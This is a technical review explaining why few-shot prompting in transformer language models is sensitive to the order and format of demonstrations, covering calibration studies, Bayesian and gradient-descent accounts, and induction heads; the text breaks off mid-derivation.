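# Why In-Context Learning Is Sensitive to Order and Format: Mechanistic Accounts

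## How few-shot prompts work and how far order and format move the answer (2020–2023)

In-context learning is the performance of a task by a language model from examples in its prompt, with no change to the model's weights. OpenAI's GPT-3 made the method widely known in 2020. A user writes out a few demonstrations, each of them an input followed by its label, and ends with a query, a new input whose label the model must supply. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, give a small "few-shot" prompt of this kind for judging film reviews:

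```
Input: Subpar acting. Sentiment: Negative
Input: Beautiful film. Sentiment: Positive
Input: Amazing. Sentiment:
```

The model computes how likely each possible next word is, and whichever of the two label words, "Negative" or "Positive", comes out likelier counts as its answer. The demonstrations could just as well stand in the opposite order:

```
Input: Beautiful film. Sentiment: Positive
Input: Subpar acting. Sentiment: Negative
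Input: Amazing. Sentiment:
```

Or they could keep their order in a different layout:

```
INPUT Subpar acting. || SENTIMENT Negative
INPUT Beautiful film. || SENTIMENT Positive
INPUT Amazing. || SENTIMENT
```

All three prompts carry the same evidence about the task, yet changes this small can greatly reduce accuracy. Zhao and colleagues found that the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 labelled 88.5% of reviews correctly when one pair of demonstrations appeared with the Negative example first and the Positive example second. When they reversed the pair, accuracy fell to 51.3%, about chance. Order sensitivity means that the prediction changes when the same demonstrations are reordered. Format sensitivity means that the prediction changes when separators, spacing, casing or template words differ but the content does not. Explaining either requires tracing how the network processes the prompt.

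### What a transformer computes

GPT-3 and nearly all later language models are transformers. A transformer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a vector of numbers. That vector is the start of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position to which every later part of the network adds its output. The parts sit in layers, 12 of them in the smallest GPT-2 and 96 in the largest GPT-3. Each layer holds a set of attention heads, which move information between positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward layer), which works on each position separately. If $x_t^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at position $t$ after layer $\ell$, then

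$$x_t^{\ell} = x_t^{\ell-1} + \sum_h a_t^{\ell,h} + m_t^{\ell},$$

where $a_t^{\ell,h}$ is the output of head $h$ and $m_t^{\ell}$ that of the MLP. (The formula leaves out a normalisation step that rescales the vector before each part takes it as input.) Since the parts only ever add, the final vector is the starting vector plus the sum of everything the heads and MLPs have written.

An attention head multiplies the residual stream at each position by three learned matrices to get a query vector $q$, a key vector $k$ and a value vector $v$. The query vector has nothing to do with the query at the end of the prompt; the two fields that coined the words did not consult each other. At position $t$ the head compares its query vector with the key vectors of the positions open to it, turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, and averages the value vectors:

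$$\alpha_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{r \le t}\exp(q_t \cdot k_r/\sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad a_t = W_O \sum_{s \le t} \alpha_{t,s}\, v_s .$$

$d_k$ is the length of a key vector, and $W_O$ is a learned matrix that brings the result back to the width of the residual stream. If three positions score 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the third score rises to 2, the first position's weight drops to 0.42 even though its own score hasn't changed. More attention to one demonstration therefore leaves less for the others. Because the weights always sum to 1, they can't all be zero even when a head has nothing useful to fetch. In trained models, most of the weight then usually goes to an attention sink, most often the first token.

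The limit $s \le t$ in both sums is the causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The second demonstration can therefore use information from the first, but not the reverse. Apart from the mask, the formula treats the earlier positions as an unordered set. Position encodings add information about where tokens are or how far apart they are. GPT-2 and GPT-3 add a learned vector for each position to the token's starting vector. The Llama and Qwen models rotate the query and key vectors by an angle that grows with position, so their dot product depends on the distance between the two tokens.

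The MLP's output is also a weighted sum, $m_t = \sum_i c_i(x_t)\, w_i$. Each $w_i$, called an MLP vector (or FFN vector in some papers), is a fixed direction learned in training, and its weight $c_i$ depends on the input. An MLP vector that points toward "Positive" and gets a large weight in any prompt about sentiment would favour that label regardless of what the review says.

At the last token of the prompt, the model multiplies the final residual stream by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. This produces the logits, and a softmax turns them into probabilities for the next token. When only two label words matter, the difference between their log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits, because the softmax denominator cancels. The margin is this difference, taken as correct label minus other label and measured in nats, the unit of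 natural logarithms. A margin of 0 is a tie, a margin of 1.1 nats means odds of three to one for the correct label, and a negative margin is a wrong answer. Accuracy depends only on the margin's sign, which is one reason it can swing so widely, because a modest shift toward one label can flip the answers to queries that were near a tie.

### Three tools for looking inside

Researchers who want to know which part of the network causes an effect mostly rely on three techniques.

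Ablation means removing a component's output, or replacing it with its average over many prompts, and measuring what changes. If recency errors vanish when an attention head is ablated, the model needed that head to make them, at least on those prompts, but the result doesn't show what the head contributed. Ablation can also make a head seem more or less important than it is. Setting the head's output to zero may put later layers in a state that never occurs in normal use, and the damage is then weak evidence of what the head normally does. Later components may also compensate for the missing output, so that an important head appears unimportant.

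In activation patching, the researcher copies one internal activation from a run on prompt A into a run on prompt B and checks how far the margin moves toward its value in A. Suppose A and B contain the same demonstrations in different orders, the margin is 2.0 nats in A and 0.5 in B, and patching one head's output raises B's margin to 1.7. The patch recovers (1.7 − 0.5)/(2.0 − 0.5), or 80%, of the difference. These shares need not add up to 100% over all components, because components interact. The method misses anything that works the same way in both runs, such as a bias common to both orders. When demonstrations differ in length, reordering them also shifts their tokens to different positions, so the researcher has to decide which positions correspond.

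The logit lens multiplies a component's output, or the residual stream partway through the network, by the unembedding matrix as if it were the final vector. Apart from the last normalisation, this is valid because the final vector is a sum that includes each component's output. For a single component, the result is its direct contribution to each label word's logit, in the same units as the margin. The lens misses indirect effects. An early head may matter only because a later head uses its output, and that output can look like gibberish through the lens. Another component may also cancel a large direct contribution.

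### The behavioural findings

Zhao and colleagues drew ten sets of four demonstrations from SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences, and ran the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 on every permutation of each set. Reordering alone could take accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. They traced the instability to three biases, including majority-label bias, which shifts predictions toward the most frequent label in the prompt, and recency bias, which shifts them toward the labels of the last demonstrations. Recency bias can be the stronger of these two. When three Positive demonstrations were followed by one Negative one, the model answered "Negative" nearly 90% of the time. Recency bias also appeared in fact retrieval, where the model completed sentences such as "Obama was born in". The model repeated the answers from the first, second, third and fourth demonstrations too often, by 8.5, 8.3, 14.3 and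 16.1 percentage points respectively.

Common-token bias, by contrast, can occur without demonstrations. It is a form of label bias, a pull toward certain label words regardless of the query. On a balanced set of 14 topics, GPT-3 chose "book" eleven times as often as "artist", and how often it chose a label word correlated at 0.67 with the word's frequency on the web.

In the prompts that Zhao and colleagues examined, the combined effect was typically a simple shift in the output. For one prompt, accuracy reached 94% when they raised the probability required for "Positive" from 0.5 to 0.68, a shift of about 0.75 nats in log-odds. The model's probabilities separated good reviews from bad ones, but the 0.5 threshold was in the wrong place. Contextual calibration measures the shift by replacing the query with a content-free string such as "N/A". The prompt at the head of this section gives "N/A"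 a 61.8% chance of being Positive, which is a shift of 0.48 nats. Dividing each label's probability by its probability for the content-free query removes this shift. Calibration raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

Calibration did not remove order sensitivity, however. *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) applied it to every two-demonstration order in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and still found high variance. Either an empty query measures the shift poorly, or order also changes how the model treats particular queries, which a constant correction cannot undo.

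In their main experiment, they tried all 24 orders of four SST-2 demonstrations, two of each label, on four sizes of GPT-2 and on GPT-3 models with up to 175 billion parameters. Some orders exceeded 85% accuracy, close to that of a model trained on the full dataset, while others stayed near 50%. Larger models reduced the spread unevenly across tasks. In the largest GPT-3, the standard deviation across orders was only 0.6 points on SST-2 but still 7.3 on Subj, a task of telling subjective sentences from objective ones. Adding demonstrations raised accuracy but did not reliably reduce the spread.

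Good orders did not carry over between models either. One that scored 88.7% in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 scored 51.6% in the 0.8-billion version, and the rankings of the 24 orders in the 2.7-billion and 175-billion GPT-3 correlated at just 0.05. Recency bias alone does not easily explain this. If every model leaned toward the last label to a similar degree, the same label patterns should do badly in all of them. But when Lu and colleagues compared the six possible patterns of two Positives and two Negatives, the ranking of the patterns looked random from one model to the next.

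Under the failing orders, the model gave most queries the same label. To avoid such orders, the proposed remedy has the model generate unlabelled test inputs and label them under each candidate order. It then selects the orders whose predicted labels are most evenly spread, as measured by entropy. For the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 on SST-2, this raised average accuracy from 66.8% to 81.8%. Choosing orders by their true test scores would have given 86.1%.

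*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) provides the fullest early measurement of format effects. It uses a grammar to generate equivalent layouts that vary in separators, spaces, the casing of field names such as "Answer", and the numbering of options, while the demonstrations and their order stay fixed. On 53 tasks, with ten random layouts each, the median gap between the best and worst layout was 7.5 accuracy points across models and numbers of demonstrations, and the gap reached 76 points in Llama-2-13B. In a wider search over 320 layouts, GPT-3.5 had a median gap of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. In one four-way classification task, dropping the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Because 4.3% is far below chance, the colons must have steered the model to wrong labels rather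 than just confused it.

Sclar and colleagues found that no layout was good in itself. When they made two small changes to the format in a row, accuracy rose both times or fell both times in about a third of cases, which is the rate expected if the three scores were in random order. A simple classifier could still identify which of ten layouts a prompt used from the last layer's vector at the end of the prompt, with at least 98% accuracy on all 31 tasks they analysed.

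### How much sensitivity remains

By 2025, order had a smaller effect in most measurements, but it still mattered. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested open models of 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and the small GPT-5-nano, mostly with 8 to 28 demonstrations. Reordering the demonstrations produced a standard deviation of about 2 accuracy points, nearly as much as using a different set of demonstrations (2.3 points). If the scores are roughly normal, the best and worst of ten orders would be about six points apart. GPT-5-nano was no less sensitive to order than the open models, but the study did not include the full-size GPT-5 or Claude, so it does not establish how much order affects the strongest systems. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that with very many demonstrations, order mattered little in classification. When the demonstrations contained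 worked reasoning, however, the effect of order grew with their number, even in models trained to reason.

Format effects can still be large. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character between demonstrations, and scores on the MMLU knowledge test moved by 18 to 29 points in three open models from 2024. A 70-billion-parameter Llama was no more robust than the 8-billion one. Newer systems are also affected. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) compared GPT-5.4 with a rule engine made by their employer, Aethis, on nine legal tasks. Where the model fell furthest behind, they attributed most of the gap to its sensitivity to the prompt's format.

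Part of the measured sensitivity comes from how answers are scored. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) had a language model judge free-text answers instead of comparing the probabilities of the answer options. The standard deviation of Gemma-2's score on a science test across 12 templates fell from 28 points to half a point. Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, likewise found that the scoring method mattered more than the prompt format or the order of the options on multiple-choice questions without demonstrations. Neither study varied the order of demonstrations. These findings matter more for estimating how often a user would get a wrong answer than for understanding the mechanism, because a mechanistic account still has to explain the large shifts in label probabilities.

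Models that write out their reasoning before answering seem much less sensitive to surface changes in the prompt. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the position of information in the prompt has almost no effect on them, and in *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (2026) the scores of two such models stayed within half a point across letter-casing schemes. The sensitivity is therefore clearest when a model must give the label immediately, which is also the setting most mechanistic work studies.

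### Two questions

An account of order sensitivity must first explain how order enters a transformer's computation. It enters through the causal mask and the position encodings. A transformer with neither would return the same answer for every arrangement of its tokens, so it could not distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". The mask and encodings that carry word order also carry the order of the demonstrations, and nothing in them marks the order of the demonstrations as irrelevant.

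The second question is why order pushes the answer toward particular labels. Architecture alone cannot explain this, because GPT-2 has the same mask and the same type of position encoding at 0.8 and 1.5 billion parameters, yet an order that worked well at one size failed at the other. The direction of the push must come from the learned weights. Candidates include induction heads, which copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and MLP vectors that favour one label word. For format, only this second question is puzzling. Removing the colons from a prompt changes its tokens, so the network would be expected to compute something different, but it is unclear why that difference should affect the label.

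## Two theories that say order should not matter (2021–2022)

Two theories of in-context learning appeared in 2021 and 2022. In the Bayesian account, the model infers from the prompt what kind of text it is reading and predicts accordingly. In the gradient-descent account, the network trains a small model inside its activations while its own weights stay fixed. Neither was developed to explain order sensitivity, but in their simplest forms both give the same answer for every order of the demonstrations. Zhao and colleagues and Lu and colleagues measured swings when the demonstrations were reordered, so these simple forms must be wrong in some way about real language models.

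### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

A short biography of Albert Einstein tends to give his name, then his nationality, then his occupation, and one of Marie Curie follows the same pattern. To predict the next word well, a model has to work out from the opening words that the text is a biography. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, built a theory on this observation. In their theory every pretraining document has a hidden concept $\theta$, which governs how the text moves from one kind of word to the next. The process that generates a document first draws $\theta$ from a prior distribution $p(\theta)$ and then draws the tokens $o_1,\dots,o_T$, so that

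$$p(o_1,\dots,o_T)=\int p(o_1,\dots,o_T\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta .$$

Suppose a prompt consists of "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and the unfinished "Marie Curie was". Its demonstrations share a concept, the biography pattern that links names to nationalities. The model was not trained on such prompts, but it learned to infer concepts because predicting ordinary documents required it.

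Xie and colleagues assume that the model has learned the pretraining distribution exactly. If $D$ stands for the demonstrations $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$ and $x$ for the query, the probability of a label $y$ is then the posterior predictive

$$p(y\mid D,x)=\int p(y\mid D,x,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D,x)\,d\theta .$$

Each concept makes its own prediction, and the integral averages these predictions, giving more weight to the concepts that the prompt makes more probable. Suppose that, once the concept is known, the demonstrations and the query are independent of one another. Then $p(y\mid D,x,\theta)$ is just $p(y\mid x,\theta)$, and Bayes' rule gives

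$$p(\theta\mid D,x)\;\propto\;p(\theta)\,p(x\mid\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i,y_i\mid\theta).$$

The demonstrations enter only through the product, which is the same in any order. So even a model with a badly wrong prior $p(\theta)$ would give the same wrong answers in every order.

A small case shows the arithmetic. Leave out the inputs and keep three labels, 1, 1 and 0. Let $r$ be the unknown rate at which the label 1 occurs, with every rate between 0 and 1 equally likely at the start. The probability of the three labels is $r\cdot r\cdot(1-r)$, so the probability that the next label is 1 is

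$$\frac{\int_0^1 r^3(1-r)\,dr}{\int_0^1 r^2(1-r)\,dr}=\frac{1/20}{1/12}=0.6 .$$

The same calculation can be done one label at a time. At each step, the prediction is the number of 1s so far plus one, divided by the number of labels so far plus two. In the order 1, 1, 0, the predictions are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 3/5. In the order 0, 1, 1, they are 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 3/5. The intermediate predictions differ, but both orders end at 0.6 because the final prediction depends only on the counts.

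A learner with recency bias would be sensitive to order. Suppose it halves the weight of all earlier labels whenever a new one arrives, and otherwise uses the same rule. After the order 1, 1, 0, it counts 0.75 ones and 1 zero, and predicts 0.47. After the order 0, 1, 1, it counts 1.5 ones and 0.25 zeros, and predicts 0.67. Such discounting would be reasonable if the rate drifted over time, so Bayes' rule by itself does not make order irrelevant. Order becomes irrelevant when we also assume that one fixed rate, or one fixed concept, underlies all the demonstrations and that nothing else connects them.

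The general name for this property is exchangeability. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, who later tested language models against one of its consequences, define it as follows. A sequence $Z_1,Z_2,\dots$ is exchangeable if, for every length $n$ and every permutation $\sigma$,

$$p(Z_1,\dots,Z_n)=p(Z_{\sigma(1)},\dots,Z_{\sigma(n)}).$$

In the example, every arrangement of two 1s and one 0 has probability 1/12. For in-context learning, each $Z_i$ would be a demonstration with its label. Items that are independent given a concept always form an exchangeable sequence, and the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proved the converse for endless sequences. If order never affects the probability of such a sequence, the sequence behaves as though someone had fixed an unknown quantity once and then drawn every item independently given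 that quantity. If a model's answers depend on the order of the demonstrations, no choice of concepts and prior can reproduce them as long as the demonstrations are independent given the concept.

### Why the prompt is not quite exchangeable

Xie and colleagues model each document as the output of a hidden Markov model, which moves through a chain of hidden states and emits a token at each one. The next state depends only on the current state, and the concept sets the transition probabilities. The prompt writer draws the demonstrations independently and separates them with a delimiter, such as a line break. The language model, however, treats the prompt as one continuous document, in which the state at the end of one demonstration affects how the next one begins, so the theory does not assume that the demonstrations are independent in the distribution the model has learned.

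Let $O_i$ be the $i$-th demonstration and $h$ the hidden state at the delimiter before it. For a given concept, the probability of the demonstration is

$$p(O_i\mid O_1,\dots,O_{i-1},\theta)=\sum_h p(O_i\mid h,\theta)\;p(h\mid O_1,\dots,O_{i-1},\theta).$$

The last factor depends on the earlier demonstrations. A delimiter shows that the process is in one of several delimiter states but not which one, so information about the previous demonstration carries over into the next. Swapping two demonstrations changes these factors, so the product over demonstrations may change. Even with a single delimiter state, the first demonstration would be a special case because no delimiter comes before it.

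To get past this, the proof replaces each factor with $p(O_i\mid\theta)$, which introduces an error of up to a constant multiple per demonstration. The transitions between demonstrations are also improbable as ordinary text, since a biography rarely moves from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". The main theorem requires each demonstration to supply, on average, more evidence for the right concept than the approximation error and these transitions can cancel. Under that condition and some regularity assumptions, the relative probability of every wrong concept falls to zero as demonstrations accumulate, and the most probable label becomes the correct one. With enough demonstrations, every typical order therefore leads to the same label, but the theorem does not guarantee this for four demonstrations. Even in the limit, the label probabilities can depend on how the last demonstration ended. The proof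 assumes only that this dependence is too small to change which label is most probable.

To test the theory, Xie and colleagues generated synthetic documents from five concepts and trained small models on them. In-context learning failed when the training documents all came from one concept or when the transitions between tokens were random, which supports the claim that the mixture of concepts matters. They then took ten sets of four demonstrations and ran a 4-layer transformer on all 24 orders of each set. Accuracy differed by 10–40% between orders of the same set, much as it had in GPT-3.

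The first of two possible explanations for this result is that the ideal Bayesian predictor for these documents is itself sensitive to order. Each hidden state in the synthetic data combines an entity, such as a person, with a property, such as nationality, and the entity stays the same from one token to the next with a probability of at least 0.9. Every entity has its own delimiter state. Going from the last token of one demonstration through the delimiter to the next demonstration takes two transitions, so the ideal predictor assigns a probability of at least 0.81 that the entity has not changed. In the prompts, however, the entity is chosen anew for each demonstration. When the query's tokens fit more than one entity, the ideal predictor would therefore favor the entity in the last demonstration. This recency bias would result from correct inference under a wrong assumption about how the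 prompt was generated.

The other explanation is that the transformer had not learned the distribution well enough to act as the ideal predictor. The 4-layer model had a validation loss of 1.50, against 1.33 for models with 12 and 16 layers. With 64 demonstrations of ten tokens each, the 4-layer model reached about 60% accuracy, while the 16-layer model reached 85% and an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, reached 96%. Xie and colleagues did not run the order test on the exact posterior, which would have distinguished between the two explanations. Their experiment does show that order sensitivity can arise without the peculiarities of web text, in a small transformer trained on simple synthetic sequences.

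### In-context learning as gradient descent

Gradient descent is the usual way to train a neural network. It measures how a loss, a number for the size of the errors, changes with each weight, and then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that one attention layer can have the same effect on a small linear model that exists only in the activations. Their task is linear regression, in which each demonstration pairs a vector $x_i$ with a numerical target $y_i$, and the small model predicts $Wx_i$. The loss over $N$ demonstrations is

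$$L(W)=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert Wx_i-y_i\rVert^2 .$$

One step of gradient descent from starting weights $W_0$, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the weights by

$$\Delta W=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i-W_0x_i)\,x_i^{\top},$$

and the prediction for a query $x_q$ becomes

$$\hat y=W_0x_q+\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i-W_0x_i)\,(x_i\cdot x_q).$$

Each error $y_i-W_0x_i$ uses the same starting weights $W_0$, so each term in the sum depends on only one demonstration, and the sum is the same in every order. This is a batch step, meaning it uses all the demonstrations at once.

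The sum closely resembles attention. Without the softmax, an attention head returns $\sum_i v_i\,(k_i\cdot q)$. If the value vector holds the error, the key vector holds $x_i$ and the query vector holds $x_q$, the head computes the gradient step. Von Oswald and colleagues put each demonstration into a single token, $e_i=(x_i,y_i)$, and give weight matrices that do exactly this:

$$W_K=W_Q=\begin{pmatrix}I&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_V=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\W_0&-I\end{pmatrix},\qquad P=\frac{\eta}{N}I .$$

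$W_K$ and $W_Q$ keep the input part of each token, $W_V$ computes $W_0x_i-y_i$, and the output matrix $P$ scales the result. The layer therefore adds $-\Delta W x_j$ to the target slot of token $j$. If the query's token starts with $-W_0x_q$ in that slot, it ends with $-(W_0+\Delta W)x_q$, and negating this gives the prediction. The query supplies no key or value because it has no label.

A construction shows only that suitable weights exist. To test whether training produces them, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random regression tasks, mostly with ten demonstrations of ten-dimensional inputs. Its predictions nearly matched those of one gradient step, including on inputs from a wider range than in training. After a simple rescaling, the trained weights matched the construction, and a layer with the average of the two sets of weights had the same loss.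 These weight comparisons are evidence that this small network also computes its predictions in the same way as the construction.

Deeper linear models did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. They matched a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step, replacing $x_j$ with $(I-\gamma\sum_i x_ix_i^{\top})x_j$. This variant also sums over the demonstrations, so their order still does not matter. Trained models with softmax attention still resembled gradient descent, but less closely.

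### Updates made one demonstration at a time

Gradient descent can also take the examples singly and update the weights after each one. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, proved that a transformer with a causal mask can do this. A fixed number of layers suffices for one update on one demonstration, and stacking such groups of layers gives a full pass through the prompt. Without their optional penalty on large weights, and with $a$ as the step size, the update is

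$$w' = w+a\,(y_i-w\cdot x_i)\,x_i .$$

Unlike in the batch step, $w$ already contains the effects of the earlier demonstrations. Take two demonstrations with the same input, $x=1$, but opposite labels, $+1$ and $-1$, and let $a=0.5$ and $w=0$ at the start. A batch step adds $0.5$ and $-0.5$, leaving $w$ at 0, which favors neither label. If the positive demonstration comes first, $w$ rises to 0.5. The error on the negative demonstration is then $-1.5$, and $w$ ends at $-0.25$. In the reverse order, it ends at $+0.25$. In both cases, the sign of $w$ matches the last label, which is the direction of the recency bias that Zhao and colleagues found in GPT-3.

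Working through the demonstrations one at a time does not have to cause order sensitivity, however. Akyürek and colleagues also showed how a transformer can carry out updates for ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights. After all $n$ demonstrations, its solution is

$$w=\Bigl(\lambda I+\sum_{i=1}^n x_ix_i^{\top}\Bigr)^{-1}\sum_{i=1}^n x_iy_i ,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The updates can come in any order because they preserve everything the two sums need, just as the Bayesian calculation with 1s and 0s preserved the counts. This costs memory. For inputs with $d$ dimensions, ridge regression has to carry a $d\times d$ matrix along, whereas single-example gradient descent carries only the $d$ numbers in $w$. A network with too little room for the matrix might settle for a cheaper rule that favours recent examples.

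In experiments by Akyürek and colleagues, large trained models behaved like the rules that do not depend on order. On noiseless problems with eight-dimensional inputs, a 16-layer transformer's predictions stayed very close to those of ordinary least squares, which is ridge regression without the penalty. One pass of single-example gradient descent and one batch step both matched the transformer's predictions considerably less well. A batch step was the best match only for one-layer models, and even there it was not close. The experiments did not permute the demonstrations, but predictions this close to an order-independent solution can't move far on average when the order changes.

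When the targets contained noise, the best match was ridge regression with $\lambda=\sigma^2/\tau^2$, the noise variance divided by the prior variance of the true weights. Ridge regression with this $\lambda$ gives the exact Bayesian answer for the problem. The two theories are therefore compatible, since the Bayesian account specifies the answer a good learner should reach and the gradient-descent account proposes a way to compute or approximate it.

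### From toy models to pretrained GPT

All these networks trained on regression problems. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, extended the idea to GPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters that had trained on ordinary text. They drop the softmax from the attention formula and split what remains into a part from the query's own tokens and a part from the demonstration tokens $x'_t$:

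$$\text{output}\approx\Bigl(W_{\text{ZSL}}+\sum_t (W_Vx'_t)(W_Kx'_t)^{\top}\Bigr)q .$$

$W_{\text{ZSL}}$ is the matrix that would apply with no demonstrations (ZSL stands for zero-shot learning). The sum has the same form as a gradient update to that matrix, with $W_Vx'_t$ in place of the error. But the algebra doesn't give a loss with this gradient. Any linear attention layer can be written this way, whatever its weights, so the formula alone is weak evidence that the model is learning by gradient descent.

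It also doesn't guarantee that order won't matter. The sum would not depend on order if the vectors $x'_t$ stayed fixed, but above the first layer each of them already contains information from earlier demonstrations. Dai and colleagues count order as a similarity between in-context learning and fine-tuning, which is real gradient descent on the model's weights. Their version of fine-tuning takes one example at a time, in the order of the prompt. Their theory therefore allows order effects and ties them to those of fine-tuning.

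The experiments found that in-context learning partly resembles fine-tuning but is far from equivalent to it. Of the queries that the model got wrong without demonstrations but right after fine-tuning, in-context learning also got 86% right in the smaller model and 89% in the larger one, averaged over six datasets. On the film reviews of SST-2, the smaller model's overlap was 91.8%, but a high overlap was to be expected because in-context learning was right on 92.7% of all reviews. Fine-tuning was right on only 73.9%. The two methods also changed the attention outputs in somewhat similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.19 in the smaller model and 0.23 in the larger, where 1 would mean the same direction and random changes scored about 0.

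### The assumptions that remove order

Both theories assume that the demonstrations are independent draws from one task, and people who write prompts often do choose them this way. The Bayesian account also requires the demonstrations to be independent, given the concept, under the distribution the model has learned. Xie and colleagues' hidden Markov model meets that condition only approximately.

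The construction by von Oswald and colleagues omits the softmax and the causal mask, and only the mask is relevant to order. In a single layer, the mask doesn't change the answer, because the query comes last and can attend to every demonstration. With a second layer it can, because the first layer updates the first demonstration's token using that demonstration alone but updates the last one using all of them. Permuting the demonstrations therefore changes the vectors that the second layer receives. However, the large models of Akyürek and colleagues had a causal mask and still came very close to least squares, which does not depend on order, so the mask makes order dependence possible but not inevitable.

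Their training probably explains why. The models learned from synthetic prompts, following a recipe from *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022). Each prompt uses a new linear function and independent random inputs, and the model learns to predict the targets. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) includes this kind of training in its definition of an in-context learner, a model whose learning rule comes from minimising error over a distribution of prompts. The order of the demonstrations in these prompts carries no information. Under squared error, averaging a model's predictions over all orders cannot increase its expected loss, so training rewards a model for ignoring order. Training on ordinary text doesn't provide this reward, because sentence order usually matters.

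In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) give this gap in training as their main objection to applying the results to language models. They also point out that the matrix $P$ contains $1/N$, so fixed weights would suit only one number of demonstrations. They further object that the constructed key and query matrices would be more than 99.99% zeros at the width of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, while the real ones are much denser. This last objection is weaker because the construction constrains only certain products of matrices, and two dense matrices can have a sparse product.

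### What each theory predicts when the order changes

Let $D_\sigma$ be the demonstrations $D$ in a different order. If they are independent given the concept, the Bayesian account predicts

$$p(y\mid D_\sigma,x)=p(y\mid D,x)$$

for every permutation, every query and any number of demonstrations. The margin between the labels should move by 0 nats. Batch gradient descent makes the same prediction about $\hat y$, as does ridge regression. Shen and colleagues call such learning rules order-stable. One reproducible change in the margin is enough to show that a model does not follow an order-stable rule exactly, though a model could still approximate one.

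The prediction that order should not matter is compatible with two of the three biases that Zhao and colleagues described. A fixed preference for common label words could come from the prior or from the starting weights $W_0$. A Bayesian learner should also favor the majority label, as in the example where two 1s and a 0 give 0.6. Only recency bias conflicts with both theories in their order-stable forms.

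In the hidden Markov version, reordering the demonstrations can change the margin between labels and, when there are few demonstrations, the predicted label too. As the number of demonstrations grows, every order should lead to the same label, and any remaining effect on the probabilities should come from the end of the prompt.

Single-example gradient descent gives a formula for the size of the effect. Starting from $w=0$, let $w_{AB}$ be the result when demonstration $A$ comes before $B$, and $w_{BA}$ the result of the reverse order. Then

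$$w_{AB}-w_{BA}=a^2\,(x_A\cdot x_B)\,(y_Bx_A-y_Ax_B).$$

The difference grows with the square of the step size and vanishes when the two inputs are orthogonal ($x_A\cdot x_B=0$). Different models would represent the same sentences by different vectors, so a good order for one model need not be good for another, which fits what Lu and colleagues observed. If in-context learning were equivalent to the fine-tuning that Dai and colleagues used as their comparison, reordering the demonstrations in the prompt should change each label's probability by exactly as much as reordering the same examples in fine-tuning.

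## Induction heads and copying from the context (2021–2025)

A model can favour the latest label by copying from its prompt, without running any learning rule in its activations. The best-understood component that copies is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it. Researchers at Anthropic described such heads in 2021 in small transformers without MLPs. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that they might account for most in-context learning in large models too.

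### The two-head circuit

Take a prompt in which "foo" stands for positive and "bar" for negative:

```
good film -> foo; dull plot -> bar; lovely cast ->
```

If every word and mark is one token, the arrows stand at positions 3, 8 and 13, and the labels at positions 4 and 9. To copy a label, a head at the final arrow has to find the tokens that come right after the earlier arrows. One head can't do this alone. Its key vector at position 4 comes from the residual stream there, which at the start holds "foo" and perhaps its position but nothing about the token before it. The circuit therefore uses two heads in different layers:

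1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head makes every token attend to the one before it and writes that token's identity into the residual stream. Position 4 now holds "foo" together with a record that an arrow precedes it. Position 9 holds "bar" and the same record.
2. In a later layer, the induction head forms its query vector at position 13 from the current token, the arrow. It forms its key vectors from the records of preceding tokens. The dot product is therefore high at positions 4 and 9 and low elsewhere.
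3. The induction head's value vectors carry the tokens at the attended positions, and its output raises their logits. Attention to position 4 favours "foo", and attention to position 9 favours "bar".

The same steps work for pairs of tokens that the model has never seen together, which gives researchers a simple test for induction heads. They feed the model a random sequence twice in a row and measure how strongly a head attends from each token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first. A head that always attended there would score 1.

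### A tie between two labels

The final arrow in the example matches both earlier arrows equally well. If the two attention scores are equal and the rest are negligible, each label gets half the attention, and the head contributes nothing to the margin. The head compares only arrows, so the words "lovely cast" don't affect this result.

Any preference for certain positions breaks the tie. Suppose the later label's score is higher by $\delta$. The weights become

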